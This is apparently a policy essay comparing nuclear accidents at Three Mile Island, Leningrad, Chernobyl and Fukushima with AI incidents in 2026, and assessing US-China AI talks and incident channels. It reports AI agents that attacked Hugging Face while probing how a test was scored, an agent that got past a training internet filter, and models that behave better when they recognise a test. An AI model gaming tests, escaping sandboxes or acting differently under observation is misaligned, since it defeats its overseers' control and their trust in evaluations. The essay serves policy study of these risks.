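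The President's Commission wanted attitudes to change, especially at the regulator. It recorded one of the regulator's own commissioners saying that the agency was still "fundamentally geared to trying to nurture a growing industry". The Nation's *After Three Mile Island* reports that the regulator then changed its leadership and drew up an action plan. Companies set up an institute to inspect one another's plants, and simulators for training operators became common. The Nation also describes a later decline in safety culture, so the correction may have faded.

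### What Moscow told its public

Soviet officials said the accident at Three Mile Island had little to do with them. In 1980 one academician wrote in a popular magazine that nuclear plants were "perfectly safe". Grigori Medvedev, who worked in the Soviet energy ministry at the time, recalls in *Chernobyl Notebook* (1989) that details of the accident appeared only in an internal bulletin, and that junior staff received a shortened version that did not contradict the official position. He also quotes an American trade journal from October 1979, which reported that the Soviet Academy of Sciences was calling Soviet reactors absolutely reliable and accusing the foreign press of overdramatising the accident.

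Some Soviet leaders were less confident in private. About a year before Chernobyl, the academy's president, Anatoly Aleksandrov, told energy officials that God was still sparing them because "we have not yet had a Pennsylvania". Soviet engineers had also responded to that accident, at Three Mile Island. Julius Goodman, an émigré physicist who had worked on Soviet reactor safety, says in the Los Angeles Times' *Moscow Rated Damaged Plant Among Safest* that the country did not build containment structures before it. The Soviets began adding them to new plants in 1980, but apparently not to existing ones such as Chernobyl. A country can therefore learn from a rival's accident while publicly denying that it has anything to learn.

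In a Soviet interview reproduced in Seventeen Moments in Soviet History's *Peace and Plenty in Pripyat*, an official put the odds of a meltdown at "one in 10,000 years". If he meant the odds for a single reactor, the risk for the whole country would have been higher. The Soviet Union had 15 reactors of the Chernobyl type, so the chance of a meltdown in at least one of them over ten years would have been about 1.5 per cent.

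Secrecy also affected what foreigners believed. On the last night of 1978, a fire broke out at the Beloyarsk plant in the Urals. The Christian Science Monitor's *Russia's 'Three Mile Island'?* repeated an underground report that the crew had been drunk, but warned that such stories were hard to verify. Medvedev says the fire started when a ceiling slab fell on an oil tank. The newspaper added that secrecy was not only a Soviet problem, since British officials had concealed leaks at the Windscale nuclear site from their own energy secretary.

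### Leningrad, 1975

In 1975, while it was building the Chernobyl plant, the Soviet Union had a serious accident in a reactor of the same type at Leningrad. On the night of 30 November, operators were taking a turbine out of service when one of them disconnected the wrong generator, and the reactor shut down automatically. After a shutdown, xenon, a gas that absorbs neutrons, builds up in the fuel and makes a restart difficult for a day or two. The operators restarted the reactor anyway, breaking the rules by pulling out nearly all the control rods. Only part of the core came back to power. That part overheated, a fuel channel burst, and radioactive material escaped over the surrounding area without any warning to residents.

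Yusov, Sheretyuk and Karpukhina (2024), in *The Leningrad nuclear power plant Accident (1975)*, reconstruct these events, mostly from memoirs, and blame a system that put electricity targets ahead of safety rules. The operators feared being punished for the shutdown and losing their bonuses.

The Leningrad plant belonged to the secretive ministry that built nuclear weapons, while Chernobyl belonged to the energy ministry. The weapons ministry investigated the accident and barred energy officials from taking part or reading the evidence. The day after the accident, a Chernobyl trainee at the plant asked to see the control-room log, but the director had forbidden staff to share it. The inquiry officially blamed a factory defect in the fuel channel. Managers, the heads of the design institutes and the operators received reprimands. Before the inquiry began, the government approved two more reactors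 of the same type for Chernobyl, one of which exploded in 1986.

The Leningrad accident did lead to technical changes. The designers added control rods and required operators to keep the equivalent of at least 15 in the core. Chernobyl's operators knew this rule but not the main reason for it. Advisers to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) found in 1992 that the operators thought the minimum existed to keep power evenly spread. They did not know what had caused the Leningrad accident, or that with too few rods in the core, a rise in power could feed on itself. On the night of the disaster, they let the reactor fall below the minimum.

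Warnings were not always enough either. In 1983, engineers at the Ignalina plant in Lithuania discovered that inserting fully withdrawn emergency rods could briefly increase the reactor's power instead of reducing it. The chief designer told the other plants about the fault and promised to correct it, but did not. According to the IAEA's advisers, many people thought the dangerous conditions would never arise, but they did at Chernobyl, "in almost every detail".

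Sonja Schmid (2011), who studies the Soviet nuclear industry, argues that Chernobyl occurred despite continuing efforts to improve design, training and communication, and was not a disaster waiting to happen. The changes after 1975 give her argument some support. If she is right, a government cannot treat its developers' sincere efforts as proof that they are succeeding.

### Chernobyl, 1986

The fourth reactor at Chernobyl exploded on 26 April 1986 during a safety test. *‘Great Tension’ Among Soviets Reported* (Los Angeles Times, 1986) says the disaster shocked experts who had been sure it "could never happen" in the Soviet Union. The plant had the best reliability record of all 15 reactors of its type, according to *Another Chernobyl ‘Not Possible,’ Soviets Assert* (Los Angeles Times). Valery Legasov, the chemist who presented the Soviet account to a meeting of experts in Vienna that August,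 thought complacency had led to the operators' negligence.

Several officials lost their jobs, and the Soviet government began to repair its reactors. In the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Seen Reassessing Nuclear Safety*, Fred Bernthal of the American nuclear regulator, just back from the Soviet Union, described new studies of accident risks, faster emergency control rods and more centralized responsibility for safety. He said Americans "were chastened by TMI", the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, and thought the Soviets were going through the same thing.

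The Soviet government was slower to admit how much of the fault was its own. The Los Angeles Times' *Chernobyl Design Flaws Made Accident Worse, Soviet Report Concedes* explains that the Soviet report to the Vienna meeting acknowledged the role of design flaws. But the report mainly blamed the operators, and it did not mention that the emergency rods could increase power, which Soviet experts first acknowledged in 1987. A later Soviet commission shifted more of the blame to the design and to weak regulation. The IAEA's advisers largely agreed in 1992, though they still criticised the operators. As long as a government blames a few employees, it can punish them and go on trusting its reactors.

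Legasov came to doubt that his country had learned from Chernobyl. In a recording translated as *Tape 5 Side A* (2020), he says that even after the accident "not a single dog understands this philosophy", meaning the basic principles of reactor safety. He adds that the Soviet chemical industry had not adopted these principles either and could at any moment have a disaster like the 1984 gas leak in Bhopal, India, which killed thousands of people.

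Confidence soon returned in places. In March 1992 the director of the Leningrad plant and other officials published a letter disputing a Swedish warning that reactors of this type were hundreds of times more dangerous than modern Western ones. Six days later the plant leaked radioactive gas. Green Left's *Russian nuclear accident not likely to be the last* reports that specialists in Moscow rated the leak more serious than a minor irregularity. But some Russians now spoke more frankly about the design. One of them, Rogozhin, told the Los Angeles Times (1992) that comparing Chernobyl with Three Mile Island showed how safe the American type of reactor was, because it had a sealed containment and Chernobyl's type did not.

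### A Soviet failing, seen from abroad

After Chernobyl, American industry officials pointed out that their government regulated nuclear power more strictly (AP, 1986). An American assessment in the IAEA Bulletin predicted that most of Chernobyl's safety lessons would prove to have already "been learned in the USA" after Three Mile Island. The industry still set up a committee to look for any new ones. According to Nuclear Engineering International, Western professionals stressed how different the Soviet reactor was and also accepted Moscow's emphasis on human error. Blaming the operators protected the Soviet designers and reassured Westerners who thought their own operators were better.

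Americans had reason to think their commercial reactors were safer than Chernobyl's, because these had containment buildings and the one at Three Mile Island had worked. But an opinion article in the Los Angeles Times (1986) pointed out that the government's five reactors for making weapons material had none. One of these, at Hanford in Washington state, used graphite, as Chernobyl did. It closed for safety improvements in January 1987 and never restarted, so some Americans did apply the lesson of Chernobyl at home.

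Japanese officials also stressed the differences in reactor design and the operators' violations. Japan's Nuclear Safety Commission concluded in 1987 that Chernobyl did not require urgent changes to the country's safety rules.

The World Nuclear Association's *Chernobyl Accident 1986* still describes the disaster as a "direct consequence of Cold War isolation" and the resulting lack of a safety culture. This is partly fair, since the IAEA's advisers also found that a safety culture was lacking throughout the Soviet nuclear industry. But the description gives engineers in other countries little to look for in their own plants.

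The accident nevertheless led to cooperation within months. On 9 May the Soviet Union told the IAEA it was willing to share information, and experts met in Vienna that August. In September governments adopted two conventions. One requires a country to promptly report a nuclear accident that could spread dangerous radiation across borders. The other sets out how countries can ask for and provide help. In Moscow in May 1989, the companies that run reactors founded the World Association of Nuclear Operators, through which they review one another's plants.

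A government could sign either convention without doubting its own reactors, simply because it wanted a warning when another country's reactor failed. Joining the operators' association required more humility, because members had to let foreign colleagues look for faults in their plants.

### Fukushima, 2011

The Heritage Foundation, an American think tank, marked the thirtieth anniversary of the Three Mile Island accident with an article titled *Three Mile Island and Chernobyl: What Went Wrong and Why Today's Reactors Are Safe* (2009). On 11 March 2011, a tsunami flooded the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan and cut off the power that cooled its reactors, and three of them melted down.

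An independent commission appointed by Japan's parliament and led by Kiyoshi Kurokawa called the Fukushima nuclear accident "profoundly manmade" in July 2012. It found that the regulator and the plant's owner, TEPCO, had known since 2006 that a large enough tsunami could cut off all power to the plant, but had put off precautions, partly because new rules might interrupt operations and help opponents in court. The regulator had also failed to pass on American precautions that might have prevented the accident. Many Japanese blamed a "safety myth", the official assurance that a severe accident could not happen in Japan. Officials who had given that assurance could not easily ask for more protection without seeming to withdraw it.

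Kurokawa went further in his preface to the English edition. He called the disaster "Made in Japan" and blamed cultural habits such as reflexive obedience and reluctance to question authority. Gerald Curtis, an American scholar of Japanese politics, objected that blaming culture lets the people who made the decisions escape responsibility.

Comparing the three accidents strengthens Curtis's objection. In 1979 the Kemeny Commission found that the American nuclear industry was overconfident and that its regulator was inclined to promote it, though Americans are not known for reflexive obedience. The Soviet system produced the same faults in a worse form. Japanese habits may have made it harder for engineers to speak up, but they cannot be the main cause of an error that all three countries made. An American or Chinese reader who accepted Kurokawa's explanation could also conclude, once again,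 that the accident had no lesson for other countries.

### When does an accident correct confidence?

These cases suggest that an accident has to meet three conditions to correct national overconfidence. The people running similar systems have to learn what happened. Investigators have to trace the accident to the country's own practices, and not just to a bad part or a bad employee. And the accident has to have bad consequences for the people who can order changes.

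| Accident, and who might learn | Disclosed? | Traced to own practice? | Costly to those who decide? | Main changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leningrad, Soviet Union | No | No | Hardly | Some technical fixes |
| Three Mile Island, United States | Yes | Yes | Yes | Training, regulation, mutual inspection |
| Three Mile Island, Soviet Union | In part | No | No | Containment for new plants |
| Chernobyl, Soviet Union | In part | After some years | Yes | Safer reactors, central oversight |
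| Chernobyl, United States and Japan | Yes | Seldom | A little | International agreements |
| Fukushima, Japan | Yes | Yes | Yes | New regulator, stricter rules |

The table cannot prove that these conditions matter, because they were drawn from the same six cases. An accident's size might also explain much of the pattern, because large accidents are harder to hide and cost more. But size cannot explain all of it, since the accident at Three Mile Island changed American practice a great deal even though its radiation is not known to have killed anyone.

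Research on other disasters offers a partial check. In his 1997 book *After Disaster*, the political scientist Thomas Birkland studied focusing events, which are sudden, rare and harmful events that the public and policymakers learn about at about the same time. The Leningrad accident could not have been a focusing event for the Soviet public by that definition, which supports the condition about disclosure. But Birkland found that attention alone does not change policy. Congress debated earthquakes more seriously than hurricanes because scientists and engineers had organised around earthquakes and had proposals ready. That adds a fourth condition, an organised group that knows what it wants done. Birkland later warned that a government can also pass a law after a disaster without learning anything from it.

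### The incidents of 2026

OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face met the first two conditions fairly well, at least among developers. Within six weeks of Hugging Face's announcement, OpenAI and outside investigators had published detailed reports describing errors by OpenAI's staff and faults in its training. Anthropic searched its own records and found similar cases.

The companies also accepted some delays. OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks, and it kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic said on 31 August that it had halted outside evaluations of its models' hacking skills and paused riskier kinds of training for several weeks. Despite these measures, another OpenAI agent got past an internet filter during training on 20 September and queried an outside chatbot, according to the Press Trust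 of India. For its most capable models, OpenAI then paused all other training, testing and use that involved tools.

Employees also put pressure on the companies. More than 1,000 of them joined calls for a slowdown over the summer, but those calls had begun in June, so the July attack cannot have been the only cause. By December, Thorbecke notes, staff at Anthropic and OpenAI were reportedly worried that unreleased models were becoming too powerful to launch safely.

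Washington changed less. On 29 September Trump and six technology companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls and outside audits. Lee and Hedlin point out that the accord commits companies to finding and fixing safety problems but does not require them to report any to a regulator. The Associated Press reported that Trump vowed the same day never to "stifle" AI. In Congress, the AI Incident Reporting Act and the FRONTIER Act had stalled. A new White House body, the Super Intelligence Force, was designing ways to report AI incidents to the government but could not make its recommendations binding.

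California passed a law in 2025 that requires frontier developers to report critical safety incidents, and New York's version takes effect in January 2027. Both states acted before the attack on Hugging Face, so their laws are evidence of earlier concern rather than a correction in response to the attack.

Developers therefore seem to have lost more confidence than officials did. Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment, and OpenAI admitted that it could not yet rely fully on alignment. The administration made no similar admission about American developers, though it agreed with China to set up an incident channel. Its reluctance to legislate is weak evidence of what it believes, since ambition could also explain that reluctance. The difference also fits the condition about harm. The attack delayed OpenAI's work and embarrassed its managers, but it did little visible harm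 to voters or to anyone in the administration. Birkland's fourth condition was partly met, since lawmakers had bills ready, but the industry also had influence.

Investigators can also blame an accident on the wrong practice. ECNS, a Chinese news service, reports that David Sacks, who had until recently been Trump's AI adviser, blamed American models' guardrails for hampering Hugging Face's defence. He wrote that there was "no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese models handle without issue". His point about defenders was fair, but the article describes the attacker only as an autonomous agent, so Sacks may not have known that it was American. Someone who read only his comment might have concluded that American developers were too cautious.

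### A warning to China, or an American failing?

Chinese state media drew a similar lesson from the same event, presenting it as a success for Chinese open models, but the Cyberspace Administration treated it as a warning about frontier models in general. The actions of Chinese companies and regulators over the following months suggest that at least some of them took the warning seriously.

Thorbecke lists several changes that companies had made by December. Moonshot reduced the hacking abilities of its Kimi K3.1 Pro model. Zhipu reviewed the security of GLM 5.3 and released the model's parameters in stages. Alibaba kept its most powerful model closed. Zhipu has also worked with Concordia AI on a scheme that sorts models into green, yellow and red zones, according to Lee and Hedlin. A developer could release a green model in full, would release a yellow one in stages or only to approved users,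 and would hold a red one back for review.

The government sent officials to laboratories to discuss restricting the release of the most advanced models. It also announced plans for a law covering AI from development to use. Wang Ruomeng, an official at the state planning commission, said AI safety was "not a problem one company, industry or country can tackle alone".

These steps do not prove that the American incidents changed Chinese minds. Most of the companies' measures concern misuse or the release of models, and Chinese regulators were already writing rules for agents before July. Thorbecke attributes the shift to debates abroad and growing pressure at home, and says officials still publicly dismiss existential threats as American fearmongering. After Three Mile Island, Soviet officials likewise reassured the public while their engineers added containment to new plants, but existing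 reactors stayed as they were. The equivalent danger would be that China restricts its next models but leaves current ones, many of which anyone can download, without better safeguards.

### When a small accident reassures

Small accidents can also increase confidence, because operators who contain one may conclude that their safeguards work. Mikhail Karrask, the engineer who restarted the Leningrad reactor, complained years later that he and his colleagues had received reprimands when they deserved awards. "Yes, we burned channel 13-33," he wrote, but they had not caused a second Chernobyl. Viktor Abakumov, who worked on the same shift, disagreed. He thought the physical condition of that reactor, rather than the operators, had prevented a much bigger accident.

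Experiments have found the same tendency. Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley reported in 2008 that people judged a manager whose space mission had succeeded by luck much more kindly than one whose mission had failed, though both had made the same decisions. People who knew of earlier near misses also took bigger risks in a simulated mission. In later work with Matthew Cronin, they found that people who saw a near miss as a disaster that did not happen became more relaxed, while those who saw it as a disaster that almost happened took more care.

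A contained accident is evidence that the containment works. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an official thinks her country's barriers are equally likely to be strong, failing to contain one escape in 100, or weak, failing to contain one in five. She also thinks the country's AI systems are equally likely to be well controlled, with a 10 per cent chance of an escape each year, or badly controlled, with a 60 per cent chance. She treats the two questions as separate. Then a system escapes and the barriers contain it.

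| The official's estimates | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the barriers are strong | 50% | 55% |
| Chance that the systems are well controlled | 50% | 14% |
| Chance of an escape in a year | 35% | 53% |
| Chance that the barriers fail if one occurs | 10.5% | 9.5% |
| Yearly chance of an uncontained escape | 3.7% | 5.0% |

Someone who learns of a contained escape should trust the barriers slightly more but worry more overall, because she has learned that escapes are probably common. The containment would be good news if she had already known how often escapes occurred. AI developers do not yet know how often they occur, and OpenAI's barriers did not contain its agents in July. The damage was small mainly because the agents were trying to find out how a test was scored.

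## Does this confidence prevent cooperation, or only limit it?

National confidence has not stopped the United States and China from cooperating on AI. In 2026 the two governments resumed official talks and agreed to warn each other of serious AI incidents. The Americans say both sides also agreed to keep humans involved in major military decisions. But the two governments agreed to no limits on what either country's developers may build. National confidence could explain that, but so could distrust, the dispute over chips or the money at stake.

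### From Geneva to Shenzhen

The United States and China held their first official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. A few weeks earlier, CNAS (2024) had expected China to complain about export controls and the United States about Chinese human rights abuses involving AI. It advised both governments to move on quickly to shared interests, such as standards for testing. The two governments raised such grievances in Geneva and issued no joint statement.

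In November 2024 Biden and Xi made their statement on human control of nuclear weapons, but official talks on AI lapsed. The Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) reports that the round planned for September 2026 would be the first under Trump, 20 months after he returned to office.

Trump and Xi agreed to this dialogue at their Beijing summit in May 2026, Guo Jiakun of China's Foreign Ministry announced on 19 May (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026). The talks took place in September as part of consultations on trade (Xinhua, *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues*, 2026). Bessent led the American side and Vice-Premier He Lifeng the Chinese side. The Americans proposed an alert system for AI incidents that threaten national security.

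Trump did not expect the presidents to add much. On 24 September, the day he received Xi at the White House, he said of AI, "I want to leave it exactly where it is." He said China felt the same way, according to Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026).

The next day the White House announced that the countries would hold a regular dialogue on the "risks and benefits" of AI, with the next exchange due by November, and open a communication channel for AI incidents. The White House did not define an incident (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*), and it was unclear what each side would have to tell the other (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). China's Foreign Ministry described both steps in similar terms (The Straits Times, *What to expect from US-China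 AI safety talks*).

In the 10 November speech in which he proposed exchanging test methods, Bessent said the direct channel would let either side promptly warn the other of a serious incident (Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026)). He also said the two countries should have no illusions about their differences (etnet's *美財長：中美已就AI設立新對話機制，防範共同風險及避免誤解* (2026)).

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes Xinhua's account, in which Xi said the two countries should work together to "ensure that AI remains under human control". Bessent announced the next day that the presidents had agreed that no AI system should carry out major military action on its own.

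VOA reports that no written statement from the talks contained this agreement. China's Foreign Ministry mentioned human control of AI but no limits on military systems, according to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*. On the same day, Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin did jointly declare in writing that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" (News' *Trump, Xi agreed humans must stay in charge of AI military decisions* (2026)). That sentence dates from the Cold War, so it was easier to sign than anything new about AI.

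Without a text, it is hard to say what the presidents agreed about weapons. The agreement might require a commander to approve every strike, or only the operation as a whole. Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. Still, the agreement Bessent described is broader than the 2024 statement, which covered only nuclear weapons.

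In Washington on 20 November, Trump said he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" because AI "may be too super". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) calls this a significant change but says he gave no details. A day earlier, in Shenzhen, he had warned that regulation could hamper innovation (Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026)).

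The United States and China scheduled their next AI dialogue for 27 November, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場* in the Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News (2026). Sky News Arabia (2026) reported that Trump and Xi would meet in Miami on 14 and 15 December, for the fourth time that year.

### What a confident state can accept

If national confidence were the main obstacle, governments would agree only to measures that suit a state that trusts its own developers. The record up to late 2026 largely fits this pattern.

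| Measure | What it asks of a state that trusts its developers | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Warnings about serious incidents | Little, since it expects to receive more than it sends | Agreed, with the details open |
| Exchange of testing methods | Little, since it expects mainly to teach | Bessent expects it |
| Humans in major military decisions | Nothing of its AI companies | Reported by Bessent, no text |
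| Joint limits on building more capable AI | Delay that it thinks unnecessary | Not agreed |
| Inspection of its laboratories by the rival | Loss of secrets for no gain in safety | Not agreed |

The incident channel could even appeal to both governments for the same mistaken reason. If each thinks the other's laboratories are more likely to have an accident, each expects to receive the warnings rather than send them.

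A government that trusted its own laboratories and feared its rival's would press the rival to run its laboratories more safely, but neither the United States nor China has done much of this in public. The Americans have complained about cyberattacks and copied models, and the Chinese about chip controls. Their negotiators may have asked for more in private, but the lack of public demands counts somewhat against national confidence as the main explanation.

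Confidence in winning the AI race, which is different from confidence in controlling AI, seems to have helped cooperation. Kyle Chan told the news agency AFP that Trump's belief that America is ahead "gives him more leeway" to approve talks on AI, The Straits Times reports. Bessent gave the same reason in May. An official who had both kinds of confidence would find it easy to approve talks but see little need for limits. Chan also thinks an AI arms control treaty is very unlikely for the foreseeable future.

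### Other explanations for the same pattern

Distrust between rivals predicts almost the same pattern of cooperation as confidence in controlling AI alone. A state that expects its rival to cheat can still join a channel for reporting incidents, because it is no worse off if the rival stays silent. A limit on development is riskier, because a state that complies while its rival cheats could lose the race.

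Both sides had fresh grounds for distrust. In July, according to Asia Times, Chinese state media and commentators thought Washington wanted talks because it feared losing its lead, and they expected it to tighten its controls on Chinese AI. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department tightened those controls. Its new rules also cover chips in overseas data centres, where Chinese companies rent computing power. China's Commerce Ministry said the rules violated understandings between the two presidents.

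The chip controls may also reduce each side's interest in a deal. The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that by the end of 2027 China would get nearly a third of its advanced computing power from rented overseas data centres and another 7 per cent from smuggled chips. If the new rules cut off most of that, the United States could slow Chinese AI without slowing its own. China would be reluctant to accept joint limits in addition to those the United States had already imposed. But the dispute has not ended cooperation. The Shenzhen meeting went ahead, and on 24 November China extended its pause on restricting exports of some critical minerals to the United States.

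Trump has objected to the cost of regulation more often than he has praised American engineers. After the Shenzhen summit, he told Fox News that he could accept reasonable rules for AI, but "not if it's going to destroy trillions of dollars of value". *Bessent* (Frudd, 2026) reports that he also said he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes". Sarah Kreps, who directs a technology policy institute at Cornell University, thinks both countries want to avoid a catastrophe but value AI so highly as a means of competition that bold joint action is very difficult (ABC News, *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?*, 2026).

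Some American officials also reject foreign oversight on principle. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, said in September that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". A government could hold that view even if it seriously doubted its own laboratories. In China, many policy advisers think the worst dangers are distant, which would also make them reluctant to accept burdensome limits now.

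Several of these explanations could be true at once. What would change a government's mind, however, depends on which one matters most.

| Explanation | What should make a government more willing to accept limits |
|---|---|
| National confidence | A serious failure that it blames on its own developers |
| Distrust | A reliable way to catch the rival cheating |
| Chip controls | A change in the chip rules |
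| Commercial interest | Limits that cost its companies little |
| Dislike of foreign oversight | Limits that each country enforces at home |
| Distant danger | Signs that its own models are becoming dangerous |

Researchers could learn most from records of private negotiations. If American or Chinese officials rejected a limit even when the other side offered convincing verification, they must have had reasons besides distrust. Rejecting it after admitting that their own developers might fail would show that they had reasons besides national confidence.

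How each government treats its own companies provides some evidence. The United States has no federal law requiring companies to report AI incidents. Distrust of China cannot explain this, because reporting incidents would hardly slow anyone down. National confidence could explain it, but so could the industry's influence or a general dislike of regulation. China's Cyberspace Administration has recently required safeguards against loss of control, according to Lee and Hedlin, which suggests that Chinese regulators do not simply trust their developers. If so, distrust of the United States or the chip dispute explains better than confidence why China has not offered limits.

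### What the incident channel still lacks

An incident channel is meant to stop one country from mistaking an accident for an attack. A 2024 Lawfare proposal for an AI hotline describes a hypothetical case in which an American military drone loses contact with its swarm in the South China Sea. Washington would want to tell the Chinese armed forces quickly that whatever the drone did next was unintended.

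The United States and China already have a hotline between their capitals and a telephone link between their defence ministries. In *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, logogram argues that a dedicated channel would be faster and more resilient, with agreed procedures and technical experts at each end. These experts might have to deal with a stolen model spreading across the world or a hijacked AI system attacking infrastructure in several countries.

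The other government would also have to believe them. The researcher Christopher LaRoche, quoted in The Straits Times, says it is unclear how either government would assure the other that agents inside its infrastructure were not part of a deliberate attack. A country that was attacking deliberately might well call the attack an accident. A warning would be more convincing if it came before the victim noticed anything and included technical details that helped the victim stop the agents.

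A more basic problem, according to Lee and Hedlin, is that AI companies in both countries do not currently supply the information the channel would need. Washington could not warn Beijing about an incident that no company had reported to it. Lee and Hedlin note that the White House accord of September sets no deadlines for reporting.

Companies may not know about an incident themselves. If OpenAI's agents had attacked a Chinese company instead of Hugging Face, even an honest American government could not have explained the attack for a week, because OpenAI did not yet know it was responsible.

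To fix this, Lee and Hedlin want the United States to require testing of frontier models, either by making the White House's framework binding or by passing the FRONTIER Act. In China, they want the Cyberspace Administration to specify what companies must report and how, and technical bodies to develop the tests.

National confidence may do more harm here than it did in September. A government that trusts its developers can agree to an incident channel without giving up much. But to make the channel useful, it has to require those developers to look for failures and report them, and it may see no need to.

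### Cooperation without self-doubt

Sheehan calls his proposal "AI safety in parallel". Each country would take the precautions it considered necessary for its own security, whatever the other did. Officials and independent experts would exchange information about new threats and ways to detect and limit dangerous abilities in models. Binding agreements would be a bonus. Sheehan insists that the two sides must not trade Chinese safety work for looser chip controls, because he thinks half-hearted work done as a concession would not succeed. If Chinese officials want only that trade, he says, the Americans should walk away.

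The proposal requires little trust but some self-doubt. A government that was sure of its developers would see little need for precautions, so it might do very little on its side of the parallel effort. Sheehan could answer that exchanges may create doubt where there was none. An American official who learned that a Chinese test had exposed a hidden fault in a Chinese model would have to ask whether American models had the same fault. Sheehan also thinks Americans could learn from how China registers and tests models, without copying its censorship.

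Exchanges might also reassure officials too much, since experts who speak convincingly about safety may have no power over their own country's companies. Sheehan concedes that understanding a risk does not guarantee action, and he would combine what officials learn in the talks with a careful assessment of the other side's interests. The officials who have led the talks so far mainly handle finance and trade, and the talks would be more informative if the participants knew the technology. Scott Singer, Sheehan's colleague at Carnegie, has suggested using company experts while keeping the companies' own interests in mind.

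**Sharing safety methods with a careless rival** suits a confident state better, since it can see itself as the teacher. As with the weapon locks of the Cold War, the state would protect itself by making its rival's systems safer. The main objection is that safety methods can leak capabilities. For example, engineers testing whether a model can help to design a pathogen need to know a good deal about how a model could do it. Sheehan replies that governments should compare the gain in safety with the gain in capability. If a technique made a model 25 per cent safer and only 2 per cent more capable, he would want even an adversary to use it. Where the details are too sensitive to share, experts could discuss their general approach to testing instead.

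The invented numbers from the earlier "better us than them" argument can be used to estimate how much leakage a confident government could tolerate. Suppose a shared method cut the risk from the rival's system from 40 to 30 per cent, but also helped the rival enough to lower the government's own chance of building first from 70 to 68 per cent. The total risk of catastrophe would fall from 13.4 to about 11 per cent. Sharing would remain worthwhile unless the government's chance of building first dropped below about 59 per cent. A government that feared losing as much as it feared a catastrophe would reach a different answer.

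If rival countries ran the same tests on their models and compared the results, each could check its belief that its own models are better controlled. Ideally, the tests would give agents a chance to exceed their instructions. A country that expects to do well has little reason to refuse, and it might learn that it was wrong.

The obvious objection to joint tests is espionage, because foreign testers could learn what an unreleased model can do and how to get around its safeguards. The two countries could instead exchange tests, and each run the other's on its own models. A country could still cheat by testing a less dangerous model or hiding a bad result, so the two sides could begin with publicly available models, where each could try to reproduce the other's results. That would be easier for the Americans, who can download many Chinese models, than for the Chinese, who can reach the leading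 American ones only through their developers' services, if at all. Britain's AI Security Institute has tested models from both countries, but Beijing might not accept a close American ally as a neutral judge.

Even honestly reported test results could give false reassurance, because models may recognise a test and behave better during it. The two governments should therefore give more weight to failures than to passes.

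Outside evaluators working within AI companies could supply much of what the incident channel lacks. With the same access as employees, they could find break-ins that staff had missed and report them to the government, which could then warn the other country. A confident government could accept this as ordinary quality control, much as companies with honest accountants still hire auditors.

An evaluator might steal a model or its developer's secrets for a foreign power, but an employee might do the same, and a few carefully vetted evaluators would add little to that risk. False reassurance is harder to avoid, because evaluators who depend on a company for access or money may soften their findings. Lee and Hedlin propose that an industry body or a government agency choose and pay the auditors and give them a clear mandate and a duty to report. A government agency seems the better choice, since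 an industry body would still answer to the companies.

Evaluators chosen in Washington would not convince Beijing that American AI was safe, and Chinese evaluators would have the same trouble in Washington. The incident channel would not require that trust, because evaluators would only have to tell their own government when something went wrong, soon enough for it to call the other government.
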